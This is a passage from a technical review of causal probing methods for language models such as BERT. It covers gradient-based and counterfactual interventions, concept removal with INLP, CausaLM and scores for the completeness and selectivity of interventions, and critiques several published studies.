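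Tucker and colleagues used test sentences with two possible structures. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling", the missing word is "were" if the woman saw both of them fall, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They wrote out the syntax tree for each structure, altered the sentence's vectors at one layer to make the probe's predictions match one of the trees, and then ran the remaining layers of BERT-large. They stopped altering the vectors only when the probe's loss had not improved for 5,000 steps in a row, and they set no limit on how far the vectors could move.

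With the three-layer distance probe, the tree for the plural reading made plural verbs more likely than the tree for the singular reading did, at every layer from 4 to 21 of the model's 24. The result was similar for a second set of sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet [MASK] ran", where the gap can take an adverb such as "suddenly" or a new subject such as "she", depending on whether the dog scratched the vet. The tree for the adverb reading made adverbs more likely from layer 5 to layer 19.

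Comparing two trees for the same sentence controls for general damage, much as comparing AlterRep's two counterfactuals does. Both trees fit the words of the sentence, whereas AlterRep had to mark a verb as inside a clause when it was outside it.

The depth probe had no consistent effect, though it too was accurate. No probe had consistent effects in a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. Tucker and colleagues took this to suggest that the question-answering model did not use the syntax the probes detected, but they acknowledged that they could not prove it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) also cautions that the effects were not robust across models or probes.

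### Properties stored more than once

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) explained the negative results differently in a follow-up study, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* They argued that BERT may store the same information in several parts of a vector, and that a probe may learn to use a copy that BERT doesn't use.

Suppose a vector stores grammatical number twice, as (1, 1) for singular and (−1, −1) for plural. A probe with weights (0, 1) is perfectly accurate, but its gradient changes only the second coordinate. If the later layers use only the first, the intervention will change the probe's prediction but not the model's. INLP can find the other copy because it trains another probe after each projection, but a gradient-based intervention normally uses one probe.

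To check for redundancy, they estimated how much information the vectors in layer 4 contained about each word's depth in the parse tree. In the ordinary masked model, the first 384 numbers in each vector contained 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the other 384 contained 2.6, and the whole vector contained 2.7. If the halves had not overlapped, the whole would have contained at least 4.8.

These estimates are lower bounds, so the whole vector may contain more than 2.7 nats. But it could contain 4.8 nats only if words had at least 121 different depths, far more than ordinary parse trees have. If the estimates for the halves are sound, BERT must therefore store some of this information redundantly.

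The proposed solution is a dropout probe, whose first layer sets a random share of the vector's numbers to zero during training, choosing different ones for each batch. A probe that relied on one copy of the information would fail whenever that copy was missing, so training encourages it to use all of them. When the researchers alter a vector, they switch dropout off, and the gradient changes every copy the probe has learned to use.

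The experiments used versions of BERT-base and three-layer probes with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. In the masked model, depth probes without dropout again had little effect, but those with a dropout rate of 0.4 moved the predictions in the expected directions. Dropout also increased the effect in the question-answering model, whose prompts included "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" At layer 2, changing the tree with a distance probe without dropout shifted the model's probabilities by at most 2 percentage points, compared with about 20 points at a dropout rate of 0.5. The effects were smaller for two other kinds of ambiguity.

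This is good evidence that the earlier negative result came partly from the probes. The question-answering model was different this time, and longer training had already made the ordinary distance probes somewhat more effective, but the comparison with a dropout rate of zero isolates the effect of dropout. Dropout also made the probes less accurate at predicting parse trees, so a researcher who chose the most accurate probe would have ended up with one that was worse at finding what the model uses.

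Tucker and colleagues then tried to improve the question-answering model by giving it the correct syntactic structure. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", the singular verb "was" shows that the cabinet is green. Altering the layer 4 vectors to match the correct tree improved the model's answers, usually more with higher dropout rates. On a small validation set, the best F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) at that layer was 73.4 without dropout and 75.8 with it. The gain has no practical value by itself because the correct tree almost reveals the answer, but it suggests that the model can use the structure the probe encodes.

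Two BERT models fine-tuned for natural language inference predicted entailment for every ambiguous prompt, and no intervention moved their probabilities by more than 1 point. Giving them the correct trees for 486 other prompts did not significantly change their accuracy either. One model started at 99 percent and had almost no room to improve, but the other started at 50 percent. That second model may not use syntax for this task, or the probes may still have missed the encoding it uses.

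### Limiting the size of the change

Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, objected that a search with no limit may damage the vector indiscriminately. Their version requires that no coordinate move by more than a chosen amount ε:

max_i |h′_i − h_i| ≤ ε

Davies and colleagues adapted a technique that Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) had used on image generators in *Adversarial examples for generative models*. Such a generator has an encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a decoder that turns the vector back into a picture. Kos and colleagues attached a classifier to the encoder and used it to manipulate the vector. Davies and colleagues treated BERT's layers up to layer l as the encoder and the rest as the decoder.

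The simplest way to make the change is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

h′ = h − ε · sgn(∇_h L(g(h), z′))

The sgn function replaces each number in the gradient with 1 or −1 according to its sign (zero stays zero), so almost every coordinate moves by exactly ε.

The linear probe with θ = (0.6, 0.8) gives the vector h = (2, 1) a score of 2, which means singular. If the target is plural, the loss is log(1 + e²) ≈ 2.13 and its gradient is about (0.53, 0.70). Both components of the gradient are positive, so subtracting a sign step with ε = 0.1 gives (1.9, 0.9), which has a score of 1.86 and a loss of about 2.00. Adding the step would give (2.1, 1.1) and raise the loss to about 2.25.

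The formula in Davies and colleagues' appendix has a plus sign with the target label. This is presumably a misprint, because they describe the step as lowering the loss for the target. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both correct forms: a minus sign with the target label, or a plus sign with the original label. For a property with two values, the two forms amount to the same step, since making "singular" less likely makes "plural" more likely.

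With 768 coordinates, the score can change by much more than 0.14 because the small changes from each coordinate add up. If a probe's direction has length 1 and equal weights in every coordinate, a step with ε = 0.1 changes its score by 0.1 × √768, or about 2.8.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps:

1. Start from the original vector h.
2. Compute the gradient at the current vector and move each coordinate by α against its sign.
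3. If a coordinate is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

Davies and colleagues used 40 PGD steps of size α = ε/10. With a linear probe, the gradient's signs never change, so PGD reaches the same point as FGSM after ten steps and stays there. The two can differ with a nonlinear probe. In the XOR example with ε = 3, FGSM moves (2, 1) past the plural region to (−1, −2), which is singular again. PGD reaches (0.8, −0.2) after four steps of 0.3, where the word is plural. The first coordinate's gradient has changed sign there, so PGD moves further into the plural region and ends at (5, −2).

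A limited change can still alter the wrong thing. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced FGSM to make image classifiers fail by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. A probe is also a classifier, so FGSM may flip its prediction while the vector still encodes the property's original value for BERT. FGSM also moves coordinates the probe hardly uses as far as those it relies on heavily. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works.

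Khorasani and colleagues use the model's own output scores to guide the intervention, which avoids fooling a probe. To change "is" to "are" in a left-to-right model, they move the representation vector in the direction that raises the score of "are" minus the score of "is". At the last layer, this direction is the difference between the output weights of the two words. The method needs no trained probe, which helped in Pythia-70M, where some probes were only about 70 percent accurate and gave unstable interventions.

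For causal probing, however, this loses part of the test, because the intervention aims directly at the other verb, so a change of verb doesn't show that the model uses number. The evidence has to come from checking whether the intervention also altered number. On agreement sentences, separate number probes gave the new value an average probability of 0.94 in Llama-3-8B and 0.93 in Pythia-70M.

### CALM and the competence score

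Davies and colleagues developed their interventions for a framework called CALM (Competence-based Analysis of Language Models). Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. In CALM, a model's competence at a task is the degree to which its predictions depend on the properties that determine the correct answer and on no others.

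The framework therefore divides properties into those that cause the correct answer and those that are incidental, which Davies and colleagues call environmental. In verb agreement, the subject's number is causal and the number of a distractor noun is incidental. An incidental property may still correlate with the answer in ordinary text, so a model that relies on it can score well as long as the correlation holds.

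To measure competence, the researcher writes down a reference model G that states how the answer should respond to each intervention, and compares it with the language model M:

C = E[ S( M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)) ) ]

Here S is a similarity measure with values from 0 to 1, and E is the average over inputs x and property settings z.

The properties in the experiment were 14 relations between words or concepts, such as "is a", "part of" and "used for". Each relation had its own task. In the "is a" task, for example, a model had to complete "A laser is a [MASK] which creates coherent light" with "device". For every prompt, Davies and colleagues intervened on all 14 relations in turn. They wrote each intervention as do(Z = 0), where 0 means that the relation is absent, not that the vector contains no information about it.

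A competent model should change its answer when the task's own relation becomes absent and keep its answer in the other 13 cases. Let o_j be the share of the model's k most likely words that stay the same after the intervention on relation j, and let c be the task's own relation. The score for one prompt is then

C = [ (1 − o_c) + Σ_{j≠c} o_j ] / 14

Davies and colleagues averaged it over prompts and over values of k from 1 to 10. The formula gives the following scores for some imaginary models:

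| Behaviour under the interventions | Score |
|---|---|
| Changes every prediction for the task's own relation and none for the others | 1 |
| Changes every prediction under every intervention | 1/14 ≈ 0.07 |
| Keeps half its predictions under every intervention | 0.5 |
| Never changes any prediction | 13/14 ≈ 0.93 |

The model that always changes its predictions gets full credit for the task's own relation and none for the other 13, so it scores 1/14. Davies and colleagues used this as their baseline for a model that uses all the relations equally. But the last two models in the table don't distinguish between relations either, and they score far higher. An intervention so weak that it left almost every prediction unchanged would make any model look highly competent.

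### BERT and RoBERTa on 14 word relations

Davies and colleagues compared BERT-base with RoBERTa-base, a model of nearly the same design with a different training procedure. They intervened on the last-layer vector at [MASK], using FGSM with ε = 0.1, and repeated the experiment with ten newly trained sets of probes. The mean results over the 14 tasks were:

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.3099 | 0.3094 |
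| Competence | 0.381 | 0.334 |

BERT was more accurate than RoBERTa on eight of the 14 tasks and more competent on 12. On the two tasks where RoBERTa was more competent, it was also substantially more accurate. The models' difference in competence had a rank correlation of 0.508 with their difference in accuracy (p = 0.064). This suggests a link between the two measures, but the correlation is not significant at the usual threshold.

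Both models scored well above 1/14 on every task, from which Davies and colleagues conclude that they are much more competent than a model that does not distinguish causal from incidental properties. This conclusion does not follow, because a model that kept 36 percent of its predictions under every intervention, whatever the relation, would also score 0.381, and one that kept 31 percent would score 0.334. Showing that BERT treats the causal relation differently would require comparing how much its predictions change under interventions on that relation with how much they change under interventions on the others.

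The averages show that the incidental interventions had large effects. BERT's score of 0.381 implies that it kept, on average, between 33 and 41 percent of its top predictions when the intervention targeted a relation that should not matter. BERT may rely heavily on incidental relations, as Davies and colleagues suggest, or the interventions may have damaged its vectors in general. Random changes of the same size would be a useful control. RoBERTa's lower score could likewise mean that its last layer is more sensitive to disturbance than BERT's, especially since the same ε may be a larger change for one model than the other.

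Davies and colleagues also suggest that partial competence explains why the models' answers can change when someone rewords a prompt or replaces a singular noun with a plural one. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the prompts in these ways.

### Assumptions behind the scores

The score treats the 14 relations as independent, but Davies and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. For example, knowing that a tree is made of bark helps establish that it is a plant. A model that sensibly inferred what something is from what it is made of would lose points. They argue that the other 13 relations, taken together, may still be a fair stand-in for incidental word associations.

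The probes may also have learned something other than the relations. Each probe received the [MASK] vector and the vector of a word put in the gap, and learned to tell correct words from answers to other prompts in the same task. Those prompts all express the same relation, so a probe could succeed by checking whether the word fits the sentence. Interventions on different relations might then change much the same information. The attack altered both vectors, but BERT received only the altered [MASK] vector, and that change alone might not have been enough to flip the probe's prediction.

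Intervening at the last layer leaves no later layer to restore the property, but it can miss a relation that BERT uses earlier. By the last layer, BERT may have already converted "a laser is a kind of something" into higher scores for particular words. Canby and colleagues later found gradient-based interventions less reliable than AlterRep at that layer.

Finally, a gradient-based intervention is not guaranteed to leave other properties unchanged. INLP's projection moves a vector no further than necessary to reach the probe's nullspace, but there is no equivalent result for nonlinear probes. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a more expressive intervention may change the target property more completely but also damage other properties more, which makes it harder to attribute a new prediction to the target. Davies and colleagues chose ε with this trade-off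 in mind. At 0.3, even random changes did considerable damage, while below 0.1 the interventions changed the answers to only a few test prompts.

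## Whether an altered vector corresponds to any sentence

Concept removal and counterfactual interventions both give BERT's later layers a vector that BERT did not compute from any text. Canby and colleagues discuss this as a general criticism of causal probing. Applied to the removal of grammatical number, the argument runs as follows:

1. The subject of an English sentence is either singular or plural.
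2. No sentence therefore gives BERT a subject vector without number, so there is no real example of what the intervention should produce.
3. Training fitted BERT's weights only to vectors that come from text.
4. BERT's predictions from a vector without number may therefore reveal little about how it processes language.

Canby and colleagues suggest that the missing examples explain why removal methods did poorly in their tests.

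The first premise is slightly too strong. "The sheep [MASK] in the field" leaves the subject's number open, so BERT does process some subjects whose number it cannot determine. But uncertainty about whether a noun is singular or plural differs from having no information about number, and neither INLP nor LEACE is designed to reproduce the vectors that BERT computes for "sheep". The last step does not necessarily follow either, because a network may produce sensible outputs from vectors it has never processed before.

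### Counterfactual interventions

Changing a property to another value avoids the second premise, at least for number. "The boys with the keys [MASK] the door" is an ordinary sentence, and its vectors show what a successful change from singular to plural should produce. But AlterRep and the gradient-based methods only make a probe predict "plural" rather than aiming for those vectors, and many vectors unlike that of "boys" would get the same prediction. Some changes match no sentence, as when AlterRep marked a main-clause verb as inside a relative clause.

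Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, showed that common interventions often produce vectors outside a model's natural range. They call this divergence harmless if the change lies in directions that do not affect the model's behaviour, and pernicious if it activates normally dormant pathways. A pernicious change can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model never uses on real text. Grant and colleagues reduce this risk with an extra training loss that keeps altered vectors closer to natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network there is no ground truth about which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

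### Changing the sentence itself

The most direct way to avoid artificial vectors is to edit the text and let the model compute its vectors from the edited version. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) did this for number and grammatical gender in Spanish, in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*. Their algorithm goes through a sentence's parse tree, changes a noun, and adjusts the words that must agree with it. For example, it changes "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("the talented programmer wrote the code") to "La programadora talentosa escribió el código", the same sentence about a woman. A native speaker checked 100 rewritten sentences and found 73 correct.

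To estimate the effect of gender on a noun's vector, they averaged the difference between the two versions of each of n sentences:

ψ = (1/n) Σ_s [ h(s, masculine) − h(s, feminine) ]

A simpler estimate uses only the original sentences and subtracts the average vector of feminine nouns from that of masculine nouns. Mean projection deletes this difference, which also reflects any tendency of masculine and feminine nouns to occur in different contexts. In multilingual BERT, the simpler estimate and the one from sentence pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.96 for number and 0.80 for gender, where 1 means the same direction. Mean projection would therefore delete nearly the right direction for number but a less accurate one for gender. The estimates from sentence pairs were also more stable across two collections of Spanish text.

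Context also led probes to make errors. Probes could predict a noun's gender from a vector for the whole sentence ([CLS] in BERT) with over 90 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to about 60 percent when Amini and colleagues added the rewritten sentences to the test set. If half the test sentences were rewrites, accuracy on those must have been around 30 percent, so the probes usually still predicted the original gender. Faulty rewrites may explain part of the drop, but a sentence such as "El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("the man gave birth to 6 babies") shows how a probe could go wrong by relying on the rest of the sentence. An intervention based on such a probe would alter information about the context as well as gender.

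The sentence pairs also show that a simple edit only partly reproduces a real change. In multilingual BERT, a single direction, almost identical to ψ, accounted for only about 20 percent of the variation between the two versions of a noun. Moving a vector along that direction would therefore leave it far from the one that BERT computes for the rewritten sentence. The remaining differences may matter less for predictions. In XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual model trained to fill in masked words, Amini and colleagues masked a word and shifted its vector by the average difference. This brought the predictions 56 to 86 percent closer to those for the rewritten sentence, depending on the property and the kind of word, as measured by the divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

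Rewriting sentences to change a property requires a parser, rules for inflecting words, and words that exist in both forms. Nouns like "puente" ("bridge") have only one gender, so Amini and colleagues could study gender only in nouns for people and animals. Rewriting also cannot show where BERT uses a property, because one edit can alter the vectors of every word in every layer. It doesn't always isolate grammar either, since replacing "mujer" ("woman") with "hombre" ("man") also changes the meaning.

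### Swapping in a vector from another input

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on two real texts and replaces the vector at one place in the first run with the vector from the same place in the second, so the new vector comes from a real input. Geiger, Richardson and Potts applied this method to entailment and negation in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*.

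The dataset has 2,678 sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ in one noun, which is more general in one sentence than in the other. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but without "not", the second sentence entails the first. A BERT-base model trained on ordinary entailment data correctly classified 94.4 percent of the pairs without negation but only 2.2 percent of the pairs with it. After further training on pairs with negation, it reached 90.0 percent accuracy on negated pairs with new nouns.

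A simple algorithm also solves the task by storing the relation between the two nouns in a variable and reversing that relation if the sentences contain "not". If BERT stores the same variable in a particular vector, swapping that vector between two examples should reverse BERT's answer when their noun relations differ and leave it unchanged otherwise.

Probes had detected the relation at almost all of the 36 places they covered, and testing every place fully would have taken nearly 300 million swaps. Geiger and colleagues therefore tried a sample of swaps at each place and chose the most promising one, the second sentence's noun at layer 3. There they made about 7 million swaps, one for each pair of examples, and searched for groups in which every swap had the effect that the algorithm predicts. The largest groups they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, about 9 percent of the dataset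 in total. If each swap had produced a random answer, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below 10⁻⁸.

The result is good evidence that the vector at this place affects some of BERT's answers in the predicted way. But the random baseline is easy to beat, because swaps between similar examples are likely to have similar effects. The largest group contained only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns. Geiger and colleagues therefore claim only that BERT partially implements the algorithm. They add that BERT may implement it for more inputs than they found, because it could store the relation in different places for different inputs and because their search did not necessarily find the largest groups.

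A swap transfers everything in the vector, including the noun's identity and any information about its context. To isolate number, a researcher would need matched sentences that differ only in number, such as one with "boy" and one with "boys". Canby and colleagues say an advantage of causal probing is that it needs only labelled examples, not matched pairs.

The original objection also partly applies to interchange interventions. The new vector comes from a real text, but by layer 3 the surrounding vectors can already contain information about the original noun, so the next layer may receive a combination of vectors that no single text would produce.

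### Training a model to forget

A third approach is to train the model further until it no longer encodes the property. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, continued BERT's training with two extra tasks. One uses gradient reversal to make BERT forget a concept, and the other makes it keep a control concept that might correlate with the first:

L = L_words + L_next + L_control − λ L_concept

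L_words and L_next are the losses for BERT's original tasks, predicting masked words and judging whether one sentence follows another. One classifier was then trained on the original BERT and another on the altered version. The estimated effect of the concept is the absolute difference between the two classifiers' predictions, summed over all classes and averaged over examples.

Unlike most studies of interventions, this one could compare its estimates with a known answer. Feder and colleagues generated 33,738 sentences from templates, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", and trained classifiers to predict the person's mood. Replacing "Sara" and "she" with "Dan" and "he" showed how much gender really affected the original classifier, and replacing only the name did the same for race. They repeated the experiment with different correlations between the concept and the mood:

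| Concept | Correlation with mood | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | None | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Weak | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| Gender | Strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | None | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Weak | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
| Race | Strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were within 0.04 of the true effect in every case, while INLP's were always too high. With no correlation, INLP also ranked race above gender, although race's true effect was much smaller. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates the effects because it does not protect the control concept. INLP may also have deleted more than necessary, as in the amnesic experiments, and LEACE might have done better. Feder and colleagues also used INLP's default classifier, which may have added to the difference.

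CausaLM's close match is a little surprising, because the two columns measure different things. The true effect compares a man with a woman, whereas CausaLM compares a model that encodes gender with one that should not. If forgetting gender moved each prediction halfway between the male and female versions, the estimate would be half the true effect. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can switch a concept off but not change its value. The comparison is fairer for adjectives, which they could delete from real product and film reviews. Deleting them changed a sentiment classifier's predictions by 0.397, and CausaLM estimated 0.385.

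After further training, the third premise of the objection no longer holds, because the altered network has learned to work with its own vectors. But the network is no longer the original BERT, as with any use of gradient reversal, so the experiment cannot show in which layer BERT uses the concept. The researcher also has to decide in advance which other concepts to protect, based on assumptions about how the concepts in a text influence one another. Feder and colleagues checked the result with new classifiers, which predicted gender from the altered vectors only slightly better than chance. Accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 points, and it may have fallen further on concepts that nobody tested.

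*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) later combined retraining with edited text. It trains a second model to imitate the first model's predictions, both for real texts and for texts that approximate their counterfactual versions. This method again requires rewritten examples, and the explanation still comes from the second model instead of the original.

### When a flexible mapping fits any algorithm

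Interchange interventions on whole vectors are coarse, so newer methods swap only part of a vector. A map φ converts the vector into new coordinates. The researcher replaces some of these with values from another input and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. Training adjusts φ until the model's answers after such swaps match those of a chosen algorithm. If they also match on new examples, researchers treat the algorithm as a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simplified description of what it computes. In most work φ is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

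Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test becomes uninformative. If φ can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different vectors, in every layer.
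- In every layer, some vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets φ identify the input, much like a lookup table, and the third lets φ⁻¹ return a vector that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. That vector need not come from any sentence. The freedom to use unnatural vectors, the original worry about concept removal, therefore also helps make this result possible.

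Sutter and colleagues confirmed the problem in Pythia models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm stores the order of the names. With a complex enough φ, swaps matched the algorithm almost perfectly even in randomly initialised models. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. But the nonlinear maps failed on test sentences with new names, which suggests that they had partly memorised the training examples.

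The theorem does not directly cover the gradient-based interventions on BERT. Their probes are trained on labels for the property, whereas φ is trained on the model's answers after the swaps, which are also what the test measures. A change of verb can therefore still be informative when the probe is nonlinear. But Sutter and colleagues show that intervening does not by itself settle the dispute about how complex a probe should be, because a flexible enough intervention can create the expected behaviour instead of revealing how the model normally produces it.

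They recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the model encodes a property linearly, and otherwise see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity. There is such a reason for grammatical number in BERT's last layers, because linear changes can reverse the model's choice of verb. The case is weaker for parse trees, where Tucker and colleagues relied on three-layer probes for their main results. Repeating those interventions on a randomly initialised BERT, and on words absent from the probes' training data, would show how much of the effect depends on what BERT has learned.

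## Completeness and selectivity: checking what an intervention did

Most of the studies described so far checked that an intervention changed the target property and little else by deleting random directions, restoring labels or testing control sentences. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, traced unintended changes to the probe, which may rely on features that merely correlate with the property. An intervention guided by such a probe alters those features too.

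### How an accurate probe can point in the wrong direction

A probe uses correlated features when they make it more accurate, and Kumar and colleagues proved that it may use them even when they don't. They deliberately chose an easy setting, in which some coordinates of the vector depend only on the property, others serve a different task, and the property's own coordinates separate its two values perfectly. The probe maximises the gap between the classes, as an SVM does. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary on separable data if training continues long enough.

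Suppose the first number in a vector encodes profession and the second encodes gender. The training data contain two women, at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two men, at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). A boundary that uses only the second number separates the women from the men, with a gap of 1 on each side. A tilted boundary that weights both numbers equally widens the gap to √2 (about 1.41), so training produces the direction (1, 1). The tilt helps because the two numbers have the same sign in the vectors nearest the first boundary. The signs differ in the other two vectors, so across all four, profession is uncorrelated with whether the person is a woman or a man.

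INLP now deletes the component along (1, 1). Take a woman and a man whose profession number is 1:

(1, 3) → (−1, 1)

(1, −3) → (2, −2)

A fair classifier that uses only the sign of the profession number assigns both people the same profession before the projection but different professions afterwards, because the projection has made that number depend on gender.

Kumar and colleagues call this effect mixing. They proved that later projections cannot undo it and that enough rounds of projection can destroy all the information in a vector. In Jin and colleagues' example, the probe used an irrelevant coordinate to cancel noise, which at least made the probe more accurate. Here, a few nearby vectors are enough to tilt the boundary.

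The proof does not cover mean projection or LEACE, which depend on class averages. The women in the example average (0, 2) and the men (0, −2), so both methods would change only the gender number. If profession and gender correlated throughout the data, the averages would differ in both numbers, and both methods would also delete information about profession.

### Removing a property from a classifier that never used it

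To test INLP on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained "clean" classifiers, using only examples with the same value of the unwanted property. The property could not help with the task, so removing it should not have affected these classifiers. The experiments covered four combinations of task and property:

| Data | Task | Property to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Presence of negation words such as "never" |
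| Tweets | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Tweets | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race |
| Artificial sentences | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

For the first three, they fine-tuned RoBERTa and repeated some of the tests with BERT. For the artificial sentences, they used summed GloVe vectors. They trained INLP's probes on data with different values of κ, the share of examples in which the task's label matches the property's. The labels are uncorrelated when κ is 0.5 and always match when it is 1.

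INLP lowered the accuracy of the clean classifiers, which stayed frozen throughout. On the artificial sentences, accuracy eventually fell to 50 percent at every value of κ, and it fell faster when κ was higher. On the sentence pairs, accuracy fell to chance at every κ above 0.5. On both collections of tweets, it fell below 60 percent.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. With κ at 0.8 on the artificial sentences, accuracy began to drop around the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length, the property INLP was meant to remove, altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

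Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that these classifiers used the property. This is a fair criticism of inferring use from a drop in accuracy alone, but Elazar and colleagues also used two controls. The first, deleting the same number of random directions, would probably not have exposed the error, since a few random deletions rarely lower accuracy much. The second, restoring the property's label, might have exposed it. If INLP had destroyed everything relevant to the task, a label that matches the right answer in 80 percent of cases could not raise accuracy above 80 percent.

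Gradient reversal also failed. On the sentence pairs, it reduced the classifier's reliance on negation words without eliminating it, and the adversary's accuracy levelled off at about κ instead of 50 percent. A probe could guess the property with an accuracy of κ even from a vector that contained only the information needed for the task. Lowering the probe's accuracy to 50 percent would therefore mean deleting some of that information. Akbari et al. and Simai et al. later encountered the same problem with nonlinear erasure.

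Kumar and colleagues recommend testing every removal method on a clean classifier, which it should not turn into one that uses the property. They also propose a spuriousness score for any classifier f:

ψ(f) = | 1 − Acc_f(minority) / Acc_clean(minority) |

The minority consists of examples that break the usual correlation, such as contradictions without a negation word. If f is right on 60 percent of them and a clean classifier on 80 percent, the score is 0.25. On the artificial sentences, the researchers could measure reliance directly by editing the text, and the score had a correlation of 0.83 with that measure. Both checks are hard to apply to BERT's own word prediction, because nobody has a version of BERT that is known to choose verbs without using number.

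### When removal has no effect

The opposite error is also possible. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) removed the two properties that determine the correct answer, and the models' accuracy hardly changed. They used entailment pairs much like those of Geiger and colleagues, in which one noun phrase replaces another. The properties are the relation between the phrases and whether the context reverses the direction of entailment, as "not" does.

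Rozanova and colleagues applied INLP to the last-layer [CLS] vectors of five BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned for entailment. One was a large RoBERTa model with extra training that helped it with such pairs. Its results were as follows (in percent):

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Entailment accuracy before | Entailment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
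| Relation between phrases | 80.6 | 40.2 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| Effect of context | 87.7 | 41.4 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Both at once | 64.5 | 20.5 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Correct answer | 78.1 | 40.6 | 79.8 | 78.2 |

By the logic of amnesic probing, the model used neither property. It might have relied on a shortcut in the data instead, although Rozanova and colleagues consider this unlikely. The last row is harder to explain, because the model's frozen classifier still gave the correct answer 78 percent of the time after INLP had removed that answer itself, as far as its probes could detect.

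Either the probes had missed information that a linear classifier could use, or the frozen classifier was using nonlinear information. Rozanova and colleagues treat the classifier as linear, which would rule out the second explanation, but RoBERTa's standard classification head has a hidden layer. Either way, the removal was incomplete for this network. It did not fail in every model, since another RoBERTa model lost 16.5 points when INLP removed the answer. The two BERT models are poor evidence because they started at 46 to 51 percent accuracy, and removing both properties at once raised their accuracy by 7 and 14 points.

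Rozanova and colleagues identify two limits of amnesic probing. First, a property with two or three values yields few probe directions to delete, and the representation may hold the same information in many others. Deleting a few random directions does no harm either, so the random control cannot distinguish a property the model does not use from one that INLP barely removed. This weakens the original conclusion about phrase boundaries, which also have only two values. Second, Elazar and colleagues did not know independently whether their properties should affect word prediction, so they could not tell when the method had failed. In the entailment pairs, the properties that matter are known in advance.

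Rozanova and colleagues therefore tried the reverse operation, which they call mnestic probing. If P is INLP's projection, amnesic probing gives the model Ph, while mnestic probing gives it (I − P)h, which keeps only the directions that the probes selected. Accuracy rose steeply as they added directions for the correct answer or for the two properties combined, and almost as steeply for the relation between phrases. Directions for the effect of context did not raise accuracy much faster than random directions.

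Keeping a direction tests whether it is sufficient, and deleting it tests whether it is necessary. When a vector stores the same information several times, one copy can be sufficient without being necessary, which would explain why the two tests disagree. A single random selection of directions can be a misleading baseline for mnestic probing, because as few as three random directions sometimes restored the model's full accuracy and sometimes did far worse.

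### Scoring an intervention with a separate probe

The frozen entailment classifier had exposed the incomplete removal because it was trained independently of INLP. *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024), an early version of *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, made this kind of check systematic. A validation probe, called an oracle probe in the early version, is a classifier that is trained separately and not used in the intervention. It estimates which value of a property a vector encodes before and after the intervention.

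The scores rest on the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities:

δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ_z |P(z) − Q(z)|

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no value in common. Completeness compares the validation probe's output after the intervention, P̂, with the ideal output. For a counterfactual intervention, the ideal gives the new value z′ a probability of 1, and completeness is

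c = 1 − δ(P̂, P*) = P̂(z′)

In other words, it is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value. For concept removal, the ideal output U gives each of the k values the same probability:

c = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P̂, U)

The factor k / (k − 1) makes completeness 0 when the probe assigns probability 1 to one value.

Selectivity measures how far the probabilities for another property have moved from their original values, P:

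s = 1 − δ(P̂, P) / m, where m = max(1 − min P, max P)

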